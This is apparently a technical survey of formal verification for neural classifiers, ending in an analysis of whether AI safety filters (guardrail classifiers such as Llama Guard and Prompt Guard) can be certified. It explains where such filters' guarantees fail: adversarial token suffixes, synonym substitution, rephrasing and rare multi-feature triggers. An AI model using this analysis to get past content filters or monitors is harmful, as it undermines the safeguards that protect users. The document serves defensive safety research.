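Both groups looked for one reason per decision. Finding a million reasons for a single image, at two minutes each, would take about four years. Liem and Dubslaff compute every prime implicant of a function, but they demonstrate this on an example with six features and leave speed measurements to future work.

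The reasons that Kar and colleagues found were also long, averaging between 98 and 214 pixels for the three-digit networks and between 280 and 437 for the ten-digit ones. Deletion doesn't guarantee the shortest reason, so shorter ones may exist, and a pixel is a much smaller unit than a word. Even so, these lengths are evidence against the idea that a few features settle most decisions. Random testing would need around 2^98 images to hit a given conjunction of 98 pixels once.

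This effort gives the auditor certainty about which inputs are relevant. Kar and colleagues compared their reasons with SHAP values and found that, on average, 47% of the pixels SHAP rated as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer. Such pixels can't affect the output, so they can't be part of a minimal sufficient reason.

### Inputs that can't occur

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. If a reason leaves 500 pixels free, it must hold for every pattern those pixels could form, and almost all of those patterns look like noise. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, object that mixing real and substituted values this way produces inputs unlike the training data, which can make a test of sufficiency misleading. For exact methods, the guarantee remains true, but the reason may need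 extra features only to rule out inputs that never occur. This probably makes the pixel reasons longer.

One reply is to restrict the solver to possible inputs. If every message that asks for a password also names a bank, the password request (x2) alone is a sufficient reason for the phishing filter to block. Liem and Dubslaff's example is an email program with six yes/no features: the basic program, signing, encryption, and the encryption methods Caesar, AES and RSA. Encryption requires exactly one method, so only 8 of the 64 combinations are valid. They look for the reasons a message is slow to decipher, which happens with AES or RSA.

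Treating the invalid combinations as irrelevant gives five prime implicants. Two, "the basic program is off" and "Caesar without encryption", cover only invalid combinations, so the filter removes them. The other three are "AES", "RSA", and "encryption without Caesar", and the third covers every valid combination that the first two cover. Liem and Dubslaff filter the diagram directly, whereas earlier tools listed every prime implicant and then discarded the irrelevant ones.

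Constraints of this kind are safe to assume when the system enforces them. If a program rejects two encryption methods at once, for example, that combination never occurs as an input. It is risky to assume a regularity in past traffic, such as the link between password requests and bank names, because a sender can break it, and the guarantee then doesn't cover the message.

The other reply is to consider only inputs within a set distance of the original. With yes/no features, the distance can be the number of features that change. No single change gets the phishing message through, so if the auditor allows only one, the decision holds without fixing any features, and the sufficient reason is the empty set. If the auditor allows up to two, the original reasons {x1, x2} and {x3, x4, x5} return. How informative the reason is depends on the limit, and the guarantee holds only for senders who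 change no more features than the limit allows.

A distance limit does not make the search easier in the worst case either. For ReLU networks, Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the shortest reason within a given distance is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Getting within a factor of slightly less than √n of the shortest length is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and for a 784-pixel image √n is 28.

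## Can the blocked region be bounded without listing conjunctions?

If an auditor proves that no score in a box exceeds the threshold, then no conjunction in that box triggers a block, regardless of how many features it has or whether anyone has thought of it. The proof also covers an AND of 20 features, which 10,000 random masks would usually miss, because the highest score in the box includes its effect.

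The solver calls in the deletion method were proofs of this kind, since fixing some features and freeing the rest defines a box. The worst case in a box can be computed with one sum for a linear score, but it is harder to compute for a neural network because the network's hidden units depend on the same inputs.

### One small network, bounded three ways

Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two ReLU units:

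y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

With yes/no inputs, this is XOR. The sum s = x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2. When s ≤ 1, the second unit outputs zero, so y = s. When s > 1, y = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s. As s increases, the score rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its true range is [0, 1].

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, finds a range for each unit separately and then combines the extremes. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 2·1 = −2 and 2 − 2·0 = 2. The bound [−2, 2] is valid but four times as wide as the true range. A score of −2 would need s = 0 at the first unit and s = 2 at the second, which is impossible because both units receive the same inputs.

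Splitting removes the error. The auditor treats the inputs that leave the second unit off separately from those that turn it on:

- Off (s ≤ 1): y = s, which ranges over [0, 1].
- On (s ≥ 1): y = 2 − s, which also ranges over [0, 1].

Together the two cases give exactly [0, 1], but only if the auditor simplifies the formula in each case before computing the range. Applying interval arithmetic to the separate units in the "on" case would still give [−1, 2].

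Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs without splitting. It encloses the undecided unit between two straight lines. Here s − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so ReLU(s − 1) is at most s/2, the line that joins its end points, and at least a·(s − 1) for any slope a between 0 and 1. The upper line gives y ≥ s − 2·(s/2) = 0. The lower line gives y ≤ s − 2a(s − 1). This bound can reach 2 if a is 0 or 1, but it equals 1 for every s if a is ½, so the relaxation with that slope gives [0, 1].

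CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, does this for a whole network. It starts at the score and substitutes lines backwards, layer by layer, until it has two linear functions of the inputs that bound the score from above and below. The extremes of those functions on a box can then be computed with one sum each. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to search for better slopes for the lines. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the bound still holds if the search does poorly, though it is looser.

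Relaxation is not usually exact. With a third feature and one more unit, the same design computes parity:

y = s − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2), where s = x1 + x2 + x3

| Method | XOR network | Three-feature parity network |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Interval arithmetic | −2 to 2 | −4 to 5 |
| Linear relaxation with the best slopes | 0 to 1 | −0.67 to 1.67 |
| Linear relaxation after one split | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

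For parity, splitting at s = 2 works. When s < 2, the last unit is off, which leaves the XOR formula. When s > 2, both units are on and y = s − 2.

Parity was the worst case for listing conjunctions, with 2^n − 1 Möbius terms for n features. A network of this design has only n linear pieces, one between each pair of consecutive whole numbers, so an auditor could bound it exactly with n short calculations. For 30 features, that is 30 calculations instead of about a billion terms.

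### Why the cases can multiply

Once the auditor fixes each ReLU unit as on or off, the network is a linear function and the worst case is easy to find. A unit is undecided on a box if some inputs in the box turn it on and others leave it off. With m undecided units, the auditor has up to 2^m combinations of states to check.

Often many of these combinations can't occur. The parity network has two undecided units but only three possible combinations, because s can't be below 1 and above 2 at once. But if each of m units depends on a different input, all 2^m combinations are possible. For 300 units, that is about 10^90 combinations.

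The number of undecided units depends on the box as well as the network. Across a tiny box, most units stay either on or off, so few may need splitting. An auditor can therefore make each proof easier by using smaller boxes, but will need more of them.

Branch and bound is the standard way to avoid checking every case:

1. Bound the score on the box with linear relaxation.
2. If the upper bound is at or below the threshold, the box is proved. If some input in the box scores above the threshold, that input is a counterexample and the search ends.
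3. Otherwise, split on an undecided unit, or cut the range of one input in two, and repeat the procedure on both parts.
4. Stop when every part is proved.

Step 2 saves work because, if relaxation settles a part after three splits, the auditor can skip the 2^(m−3) combinations inside it.

A verifier is sound if it proves only true statements, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. The XOR network's score never exceeds 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2, so it could not rule out a block if the network blocked inputs that score above 1.5. A single pass of linear relaxation has the same weakness on the parity network, where its upper limit is 1.67. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because only linear functions remain once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, but it may take too long to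 be practical.

### Deciding is hard, and counting is harder

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network violates a property on a box is NP-complete. The hardness can be shown by encoding 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x1 or x2 or not x3". For 0/1 inputs, the unit ReLU(x3 − x1 − x2) outputs 1 if that clause fails and 0 if it holds, so summing one such unit per clause counts the failures. The expression xi − ReLU(2xi − 1) is zero only when xi is 0 or 1, so the network can use it to exclude values in between. The 3-SAT problem then has a solution exactly when some input makes the failure count and all of these expressions zero. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

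This describes the worst case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Three of the seven verifiers solved the whole benchmark.

Counting the violations is harder than deciding whether there is one. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting them is #P-complete. The proof shows that Katz's encoding matches each solution of the puzzle with exactly one violating input, so counting violations would also count solutions. Counting is #P-complete even for linear classifiers, so an auditor may be able to show that a box contains a blocked message but have no practical way to calculate exactly what share of the box the classifier blocks.

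### Listing regions instead of conjunctions

An auditor could also try to describe the whole blocked region as a collection of boxes. The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues uses a verifier to check whether each box contains an input that violates the property and whether it contains one that satisfies it. If the box contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half and checks each half. It stops when every box contains only violating inputs or only satisfying ones. For a toy network with two inputs, each given to two decimal places, it finds that 8,951 of 10,201 input pairs (87.7%) violate the property. Each check is an NP-complete problem, and Marzari and colleagues report that the algorithm can't handle even moderately large networks.

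A list of boxes is still a list of conjunctions, since a box such as "x1 is below 0.5 and x2 is above 0.5" is a conjunction of conditions. The list can therefore be too long for the same reasons as a list of rules. Suppose the XOR network blocks inputs with y > ½. The blocked region is then a diagonal band across the square, with x1 + x2 between ½ and 1½, which two linear inequalities describe completely. Cutting the square into quarters seven times produces 128 boxes inside the band that cover 99.5% of it, and no finite number of such boxes covers all of it.

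Later methods approximate the preimage, which is the set of inputs that lead to a given output, and may cover only part of it. The blocked region is the preimage of all scores above the threshold. PREMAP uses linear bounds to prove that each region it lists lies wholly inside the preimage, and it adds regions until they cover a chosen share of the preimage's volume.

ε-ProVe, by contrast, relies on sampling. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, use a result that Samuel Wilks published in 1942. If n random inputs from a box all satisfy a property, then with confidence 1 − R^n at least a share R of the box satisfies it. For 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of a box is safe, 1,379 samples are enough, whatever the network looks like inside.

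*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) introduces RF-ProVe, which is designed to produce shorter lists. RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random inputs with the network's output and trains many decision trees on them, each at most five splits deep. Every leaf that contains only positive examples becomes a candidate box. RF-ProVe then draws fresh samples from each candidate that has too few examples and drops the box if any sample is negative. Without this check, more than 3% of the listed volume was wrong in two of the three control tasks.

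Marzari and colleagues compared the methods on small networks that control vehicles or advise pilots. VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, has nine outputs, and Dubins rejoin, a formation-flying task, has eight. The other two tasks are standard control problems. Cart-pole has a state of four numbers and a network with two outputs, while lunar lander has a state of eight numbers and a network with four outputs. The target was 90% coverage of the preimage for VCAS and Dubins rejoin, and 75% for the other two. Each cell gives the number of regions, the coverage reached and the time taken.

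| Method | VCAS | Cart-pole | Lunar lander | Dubins rejoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact splitting | 131, 100%, 6,352 s | too large | too large | too large |
| PREMAP | 15, 90.8%, 13 s | 66, 75.5%, 32 s | 97, 75.1%, 85 s | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 122, 90.5%, 0.7 s | 72, 76.5%, 2 s | 440, 76.5%, 12 s | 4,929, 85.0%, 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 15, 90.5%, 0.3 s | 22, 76.8%, 4.5 s | 42, 75.6%, 59 s | 136, 90.1%, 66 s |

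RF-ProVe was the only method to reach the target on Dubins rejoin, and about 0.3% of the volume it listed there was wrong. Marzari and colleagues left out image classifiers, partly because PREMAP and ε-ProVe already performed poorly on this task.

RF-ProVe also has a theorem that guarantees coverage, but the experiments don't meet its conditions. At their settings, the theorem requires more than 1.4 million training samples for a network with two inputs and more than 1.4 billion for one with four. The coverage figures in the table are therefore estimates from random samples, which are a reasonable way to measure volume but don't prove the coverage.

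Volume is the wrong measure for rare triggers. Suppose a classifier also blocks any input with x1 + … + x20 > 19.5, which for yes/no features is an AND of 20. That region has a volume of about 4 × 10^−25 within the unit box, so a list could cover 99.9999% of the blocked volume and leave it out. The sampling guarantee can also miss rare triggers, because it allows half a percent of a "safe" box to be unsafe, and an AND of eight yes/no features is active on only 0.4% of inputs. In RF-ProVe's trees, a leaf five questions deep can't specify a conjunction of more than five conditions.

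Region lists can still be a good way to find violations. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a network to mark the states from which a small racing car can stay safe. They use a method like RF-ProVe to find regions where the network is wrong, sample states from those regions, check each one exactly, and retrain on the real errors. A region that is partly wrong only wastes some samples. The final guarantee comes from an exact solver that checks the whole state space, not from the region list, and it assumes that the car behaves as the learned model of its motion predicts.

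### How large a network can a verifier handle?

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between verification tools, gives the best public measure of scale. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 regular and 8 extended benchmarks. The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended.

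The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 2,575 problems in the regular benchmarks, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. The table shows its results on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Inputs covered by each problem | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
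| cersyve (control) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | the whole state space | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of aircraft states | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| safeNLP (text) | 4,000 | 30 | a box around variants of one sentence | 433 | 647 | 100% |
| ViT (images) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | one image, each value changed by up to 1/255 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | variants of one image | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
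| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | variants of one image | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| VGG-16 (images) | 138 million | 150,528 | one image, with one to all pixels changed | 17 | 1 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the small vision transformers (ViT), yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of the VGG-16 problems. Some of those problems allow only a single randomly chosen pixel to change, which probably leaves most of the network's units decided. The vision transformers are harder partly because attention, the operation that relates different parts of the input, involves more complicated functions than ReLU.

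The solved shares also depend on how the organisers chose the problems. For ViT, the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, removed images that basic linear bounds could settle and images for which an attack easily found an error, so the 62.5% is a share of the difficult cases only. For the other 75 problems, α,β-CROWN found neither a proof nor a counterexample within 100 seconds.

For an auditor, the size of the box is the more serious limit. The only benchmark in the table that covers every possible input has between two and six input variables. Each image proof covers only tiny changes to one picture. A ViT box extends 1/255 in each direction for each of 3,072 values, so covering all images would take about 10^6,468 such boxes. These proofs can show that no conjunction of tiny changes flips one decision, but they don't bound the blocked region as a whole.

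The safeNLP result is closest to the problem of a text filter. Its two networks each have one hidden layer of 128 units and take a sentence as a list of 30 numbers. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, each with a limit of 20 seconds. In 60% of them, it found that the box contained a point the network misclassified, so a verifier can settle every problem and still not give the auditor the bound they wanted.

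A network's developer can also make verification harder without changing what the network does. Relusplitter, another of the 2025 benchmarks, takes a network and a property and produces an equivalent network with more undecided units. α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the benchmark's problems, and the next best tool solved 35%.

All these figures predate the 2026 competition, scheduled for 24 and 25 July in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*). Newer tools may well solve more of the image problems, but covering every possible image would require a very different kind of progress.

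### When a verifier is wrong

A bound is only as reliable as the program that calculates it. SoundnessBench, a 2025 benchmark, consists of 50 problems, each with a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof is false. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, found 30 but claimed 12 false proofs, and CORA claimed 18 false proofs.

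Rounding makes such errors harder to judge. Different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently, so an input that crosses the threshold on one machine may not cross it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once allowing a difference of one millionth. On CIFAR-100, a tool called NNV claimed 190 proofs out of 200 problems and came first with no tolerance. But α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's claims had to be wrong if those counterexamples were valid. With the tolerance, the organisers penalised 19 claims and NNV came last. One of NNV's methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

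SobolBox uses sampling instead of proof. It spreads test points evenly over a box, refines the most extreme scores it finds, and reports that the property holds if no tested point violates it. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. On safeNLP, the organisers penalised it 21 times under the strict rule and 403 times with the tolerance. The safeNLP networks have only 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters, so sampling can miss violations even in a classifier far smaller than a practical safety filter.

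Kaulen and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. An auditor would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

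## What stops these proofs from reaching a transformer that screens text?

Verifiers can prove or disprove properties of the safeNLP text networks, which have about 4,000 parameters, but working safety filters have millions or billions. Most of these filters are transformers, which split text into tokens and combine information across them using an operation called attention. Faster hardware alone wouldn't make them verifiable, because bounds widen as they pass through attention and text has no natural equivalent of a small change to a pixel. An auditor would also have to define which messages are harmful, even if they could bound a filter's score over any set of messages.

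### The filters and their sizes

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "guardrail classifier" for everything from rule-based systems to fine-tuned language models. The largest learned filters are language models that developers have trained further to judge text. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, takes a conversation and a list of prohibited categories as input and generates the word "safe" or "unsafe". The probability it assigns to "unsafe" serves as its score. The original version had 7 billion parameters, and Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, has 12 billion.

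Other filters use encoders, which are transformers that turn a text into a list of numbers for classification and don't generate text. For example, Llama Prompt Guard 2, which screens for attempts to override a model's instructions, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters.

A probe is smaller still, because it only calculates a linear score from activations that the main language model already produces. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ uses probes of this kind. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a probe on one layer needs only 4,097 parameters. But those activations depend on every layer below, so a proof about how the probe responds to text also has to cover most of the language model.

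| Filter | Parameters a proof must cover | Multiple of the safeNLP networks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22 million or 86 million | 5,000 or 20,000 |
| Probe on a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B | up to 8 billion | 2 million |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 3 million |

Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 verification competition, in which SafeNLP was the only text benchmark. A separate encoder turns each sentence into the numbers that SafeNLP's networks take as input, and the proofs don't cover that encoder. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark was still in use a year later, when α,β-CROWN won the competition again.

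### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

An attention head gives each token three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head multiplies that token's query by each token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to give each token a score. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

In a ReLU network, a verifier only has to multiply uncertain numbers by fixed weights. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the message, so the verifier has to bound products of two uncertain numbers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, extended linear relaxation to this case by enclosing each product between two planes. If q lies between qL and qU, and k between kL and kU, the upper plane is

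q·k ≤ kU·q + qL·k − qL·kU

When q and k both lie between −1 and 1, the plane is q − k + 1. It is exact at three corners of the square, but at q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3, although the product is −1. The mirror-image plane, k − q + 1, is equally valid and makes the same error at the opposite corner. Taking the lower of the two planes at each point would be tighter, but the result wouldn't be linear, and the number of cases would grow exponentially as the verifier carried it through the network.

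*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) mixes the two planes, weighting one by 1 − α and the other by α, and searches for the best α for each product by gradient descent. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, as with the slopes in α-CROWN. In the example, α = ½ gives an upper bound of 1 everywhere, which is the true maximum.

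They tested this on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. Each task was to find the largest distance one word's embedding could move while the decision provably stayed the same. With one layer, the search did about as well as the method of Shi and colleagues. With six layers, it certified distances up to 3.6 times as large, but took an average of 16 minutes per task on one dataset, compared with 11 seconds.

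In 2021, Gregory Bonaert and colleagues developed DeepT, which can prove that a transformer's classification of a text won't change when words are replaced with synonyms. It tracks uncertainty with zonotopes, symmetric shapes that record which quantities vary together.

Transformers usually divide each token's activations by their standard deviation, which is another source of error. The one- to six-layer models that Liu and colleagues tested omit this step. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) considers a token in GPT-2 small, a language model with 768 activations per token. If the token can move a fixed total distance, a method that bounds each activation separately lets all of them move nearly that far at once. The method therefore overestimates the second-order part of the change in variance, which grows with the square of the distance, by a factor of 767.

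### Softmax ties the tokens together

Softmax creates a different problem because raising one token's weight lowers all the others. Suppose a head reads three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2, and each score can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each weight is then at most e/(e + 2), or 0.576. A verifier that treats the weights separately gets an upper limit of 0.576·1 + 0.576·2 = 1.73, which is impossible to reach because the two weights would add up to more than 1. The true maximum is 1.36, when the token with value 2 has the highest possible score and the other two have the lowest.

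Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove in *Vertex-Softmax* that the maximum is always reached by giving some number of the highest-valued tokens their highest possible scores and the rest their lowest. A verifier just has to try each possible number, so for 1,000 tokens it checks 1,001 cases instead of 2^1000.

They added this exact calculation to a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on image classifiers with a single attention layer. For telling handwritten 0s from 1s, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify rose from 20% to 78%. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. They also prove that no method can do better using only a separate range for each score, so a tighter bound has to use information about how the scores and values vary together.

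Ataei uses some of that information by relaxing a whole attention head at once. He tested this on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, one at a time, allowing each token's vector to move by a small share of its length. For heads reading five tokens, the table shows the median error of his certificate and of CROWN, as a share of the range over which the head's output can actually move.

| Movement allowed per token | CROWN | Conic certificate |
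|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 19% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 9.8% |

At a 1% perturbation, CROWN's error is more than twice the range it is meant to bound. The conic certificate is much tighter, but computing it took a median of 22, 115 and 382 seconds for heads with 5, 9 and 13 input tokens, while CROWN took a few hundredths of a second at most. A safety filter may have to process thousands of tokens, and replacing a word probably moves its embedding by much more than 1%.

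No method is likely to be both exact and fast on every head. Ataei proves that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for a single head with two tokens, if both tokens can vary within boxes and one of them supplies the query. Once the scores can move by one or two units, even approximating the worst case to within 0.5% of the output range is NP-hard.

### Errors add up through the layers

The largest problems that these methods have handled are still far from a filter:

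| Method | Network | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 6 layers, or TinyBERT with 4 | the embedding of one word |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | 1 attention layer, images in up to 49 patches | every pixel, slightly |
| Ataei | 1 head of GPT-2 small, up to 13 tokens | every token, slightly |

Each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's bounds, so errors accumulate. If each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers needlessly doubled the width of the bounds, the final range would be about 4 billion times too wide. Real errors don't grow this regularly, but doubling may be an underestimate. When Ataei applied CROWN to the nonlinear part of single GPT-2 blocks, the bounds were typically around a hundred times larger than the largest value he could find, even though only one token's vector changed, by at most 0.2% of its length.

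When a proof fails, an auditor can't tell whether the filter has a dangerous conjunction or the bounds were too loose to rule one out. Ataei likewise notes that a weak certificate doesn't necessarily mean the model is fragile.

### Text has no small neighbourhood

An image verifier can check whether a classifier's decision stays the same when every pixel changes by 1/255. It should, because people can't see the difference. A small change to a word's embedding has no comparable meaning for a reader. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region they certify around a word may contain few meaningful words, which limits the practical value of their proofs for language.

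A word-substitution certificate is based on words instead of distances. The auditor lists acceptable replacements for each word in a message, such as "passcode" and "PIN" for "password". The certificate proves that the filter's decision is the same for every combination of replacements. It therefore covers every conjunction of the listed words, including one that requires 20 particular synonyms at once.

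Testing the combinations one by one soon becomes impossible. If each of L words has m replacements, there are (m + 1)^L variants, counting the original. If at most r words may change, the number of new variants is

C(L,1)·m + C(L,2)·m² + … + C(L,r)·m^r

The table gives the number for a message of 100 words with four replacements each.

| Words that may change | Variants | Time at 1,000 a second |
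|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | under a second |
| up to 3 | 10.4 million | 3 hours |
| up to 5 | 78 billion | 2.5 years |
| all 100 | 8 × 10^69 | 2.5 × 10^59 years |

Exhaustive testing is therefore a practical way to get a proof when only two or three words may change, whatever the size of the filter. When more words may change, the auditor needs bounds. In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues showed how to compute them by drawing a box around the embeddings of each word's permitted replacements and propagating the boxes through the network. They also trained networks to keep those bounds tight. A proof that holds for the boxes also holds for the words inside them. But a box around five words contains a vast number of points that aren't words, and any one of them can make the proof fail.

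Surprisingly, the discreteness of words isn't what makes the problem hard. Ataei shows that for a single attention head, an auditor can find the exact worst case over every combination of listed words. Let token j have score sj and value hj in the direction of interest. The output of the head is

Σ e^(sj)·hj / Σ e^(sj)

and it exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σ e^(sj)·(hj − λ) > 0

If the query is fixed, each word affects only its own term, so the auditor can pick the best replacement for each word separately. With 20 words and five options each, the auditor compares 100 terms for each λ instead of testing 95 trillion combinations, and finds the maximum by repeating the calculation for different values of λ. If the word that supplies the query can also change, the auditor repeats the whole search for each of that word's options.

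This shortcut works because the terms are independent. After the first layer, attention has mixed information from the whole message into each token. Replacing one word can then change every term, so the auditor can no longer choose each replacement separately.

Even a successful substitution proof covers only swaps to the listed words. A sender can also rephrase a sentence, misspell a word or switch languages, and the number of ways to do this has no obvious limit.

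### A certificate that avoids looking inside

Some methods provide guarantees for full-sized filters by adding a procedure around the filter instead of analysing its layers. In 2024, Aounon Kumar and colleagues published one such method, called erase-and-check. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt to get it past a filter. The procedure removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs the filter on each shortened version and on the full text. It blocks the prompt if the filter blocks any of these 21 versions. One of them is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter blocks that prompt alone, no suffix of 20 tokens or fewer can get it through.

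This is a bound on conjunctions that holds for every possible suffix and needs only black-box access. However, it applies to the filter and the procedure together, so the filter alone may still have the weakness. It also doesn't protect against a harmful prompt that the filter misses even without a suffix. Harmless messages are more likely to be blocked, because any of a message's shortened versions can trigger a block.

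The computation required rises sharply if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a text of 100 tokens with up to five insertions, the procedure has to check about 79 million versions.

### Nobody can define harmful text for a verifier

A verifier needs a specification, which consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the output must satisfy. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, the inputs can be ranges of speeds, distances and angles, and the condition can rule out certain advice. For a safety filter, the natural specification is that it blocks every harmful message. Checking this would require a formula that correctly identifies harmful messages, but such a formula would already be a perfect filter and would make the learned one unnecessary.

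Proofs about small changes assume that each variant deserves the same decision as the original. That is reasonable for tiny changes to pixels but risky for text, where a single word can change the meaning completely. For example, "How do I kill this process?" is an ordinary computing question, but replacing "process" with "person" makes it a question about killing someone. Proving that the filter makes the same decision on both would show that it gets one of them wrong.

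An auditor could ask a narrower, precise question, such as whether adding any of a thousand known attack strings to any prompt in a fixed set turns a block into a pass. Testing every pair answers this completely, but only for attacks already collected.

### Certifying regions of harmful activations

Kezins and colleagues, who describe their study as the first formal safety analysis of guardrail classifiers, use examples in place of the missing definition. Their analysis starts from the activations just before the final decision, so it doesn't have to deal with attention or the problem of small changes to text.

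They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each consists of a transformer followed by a head, which calculates a linear score from the transformer's final activations and converts it into a probability with a sigmoid function. The analysis has four steps:

1. Run 10,000 harmful exchanges from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech, through the classifier. Record the final activations of the token that summarises each exchange.
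2. Rotate the coordinate axes to follow the main directions in which these points vary. This doesn't change any score, but it allows a tighter box.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all the points. Alternatively, group the points into clusters first and draw a box around each cluster.
4. Calculate the lowest score in each box and compare it with the threshold.

The last step takes a single sum, as for a linear filter, because the sigmoid doesn't change which point scores lowest. If the lowest score is above the threshold, the head classifies every point in the box as harmful. Otherwise, the box contains a counterexample.

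Each classifier has two thresholds. The optimal threshold gives the best balance between catching harmful exchanges and passing harmless ones in a test set with 100 of each. The pessimistic threshold is the lowest score of any harmful exchange in that test set, so it catches all 100.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped distributions, to the harmful activations. A mixture's coverage is the share of the fitted distribution that scores above the threshold.

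| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Single box, either threshold | counterexample | counterexample | counterexample |
| Several boxes, either threshold | counterexample | counterexample | counterexample |
| Gaussian coverage, optimal threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Gaussian coverage, pessimistic threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |
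| Lowest score among the 10,000 exchanges | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Every box configuration contained a counterexample. Kezins and colleagues conclude that none of the classifiers has a deterministic safety guarantee over the region of harmful text, and that red-teaming, in which people search for attacks, can't replace verification.

### Why every box failed

The single boxes had to fail because each contains all 10,000 exchanges by construction, and the last row of the table shows that at least one of those exchanges scored below both thresholds. That exchange is itself a counterexample, and the auditor could have found it by running the classifier on the 10,000 exchanges and looking at the lowest score. Any smaller box that contains such an exchange fails for the same reason, though the clustering method can leave some points out of every cluster.

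Kezins and colleagues cite these low scores as evidence that the counterexamples aren't just a side effect of drawing the boxes too large. That is fair, because the classifiers do miss some harmful text. But ordinary testing found those errors, and the verification added no new ones that anyone can read. As Kezins and colleagues acknowledge, a point in activation space can't be turned back into a message.

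A more informative test would exclude the exchanges that the classifier gets wrong and draw the boxes around the rest. The proof would probably still fail because of the boxes' shape. Suppose 4,096 activations are independent and normally distributed, and contribute equally to the score. Among 10,000 exchanges, each activation's lowest value will be about 3.9 standard deviations below its average. The worst corner of the box combines all 4,096 of these lowest values, so its score is about 250 standard deviations below the average score. The proof can succeed only if the head classifies that corner correctly, even though no real exchange would come close to it.

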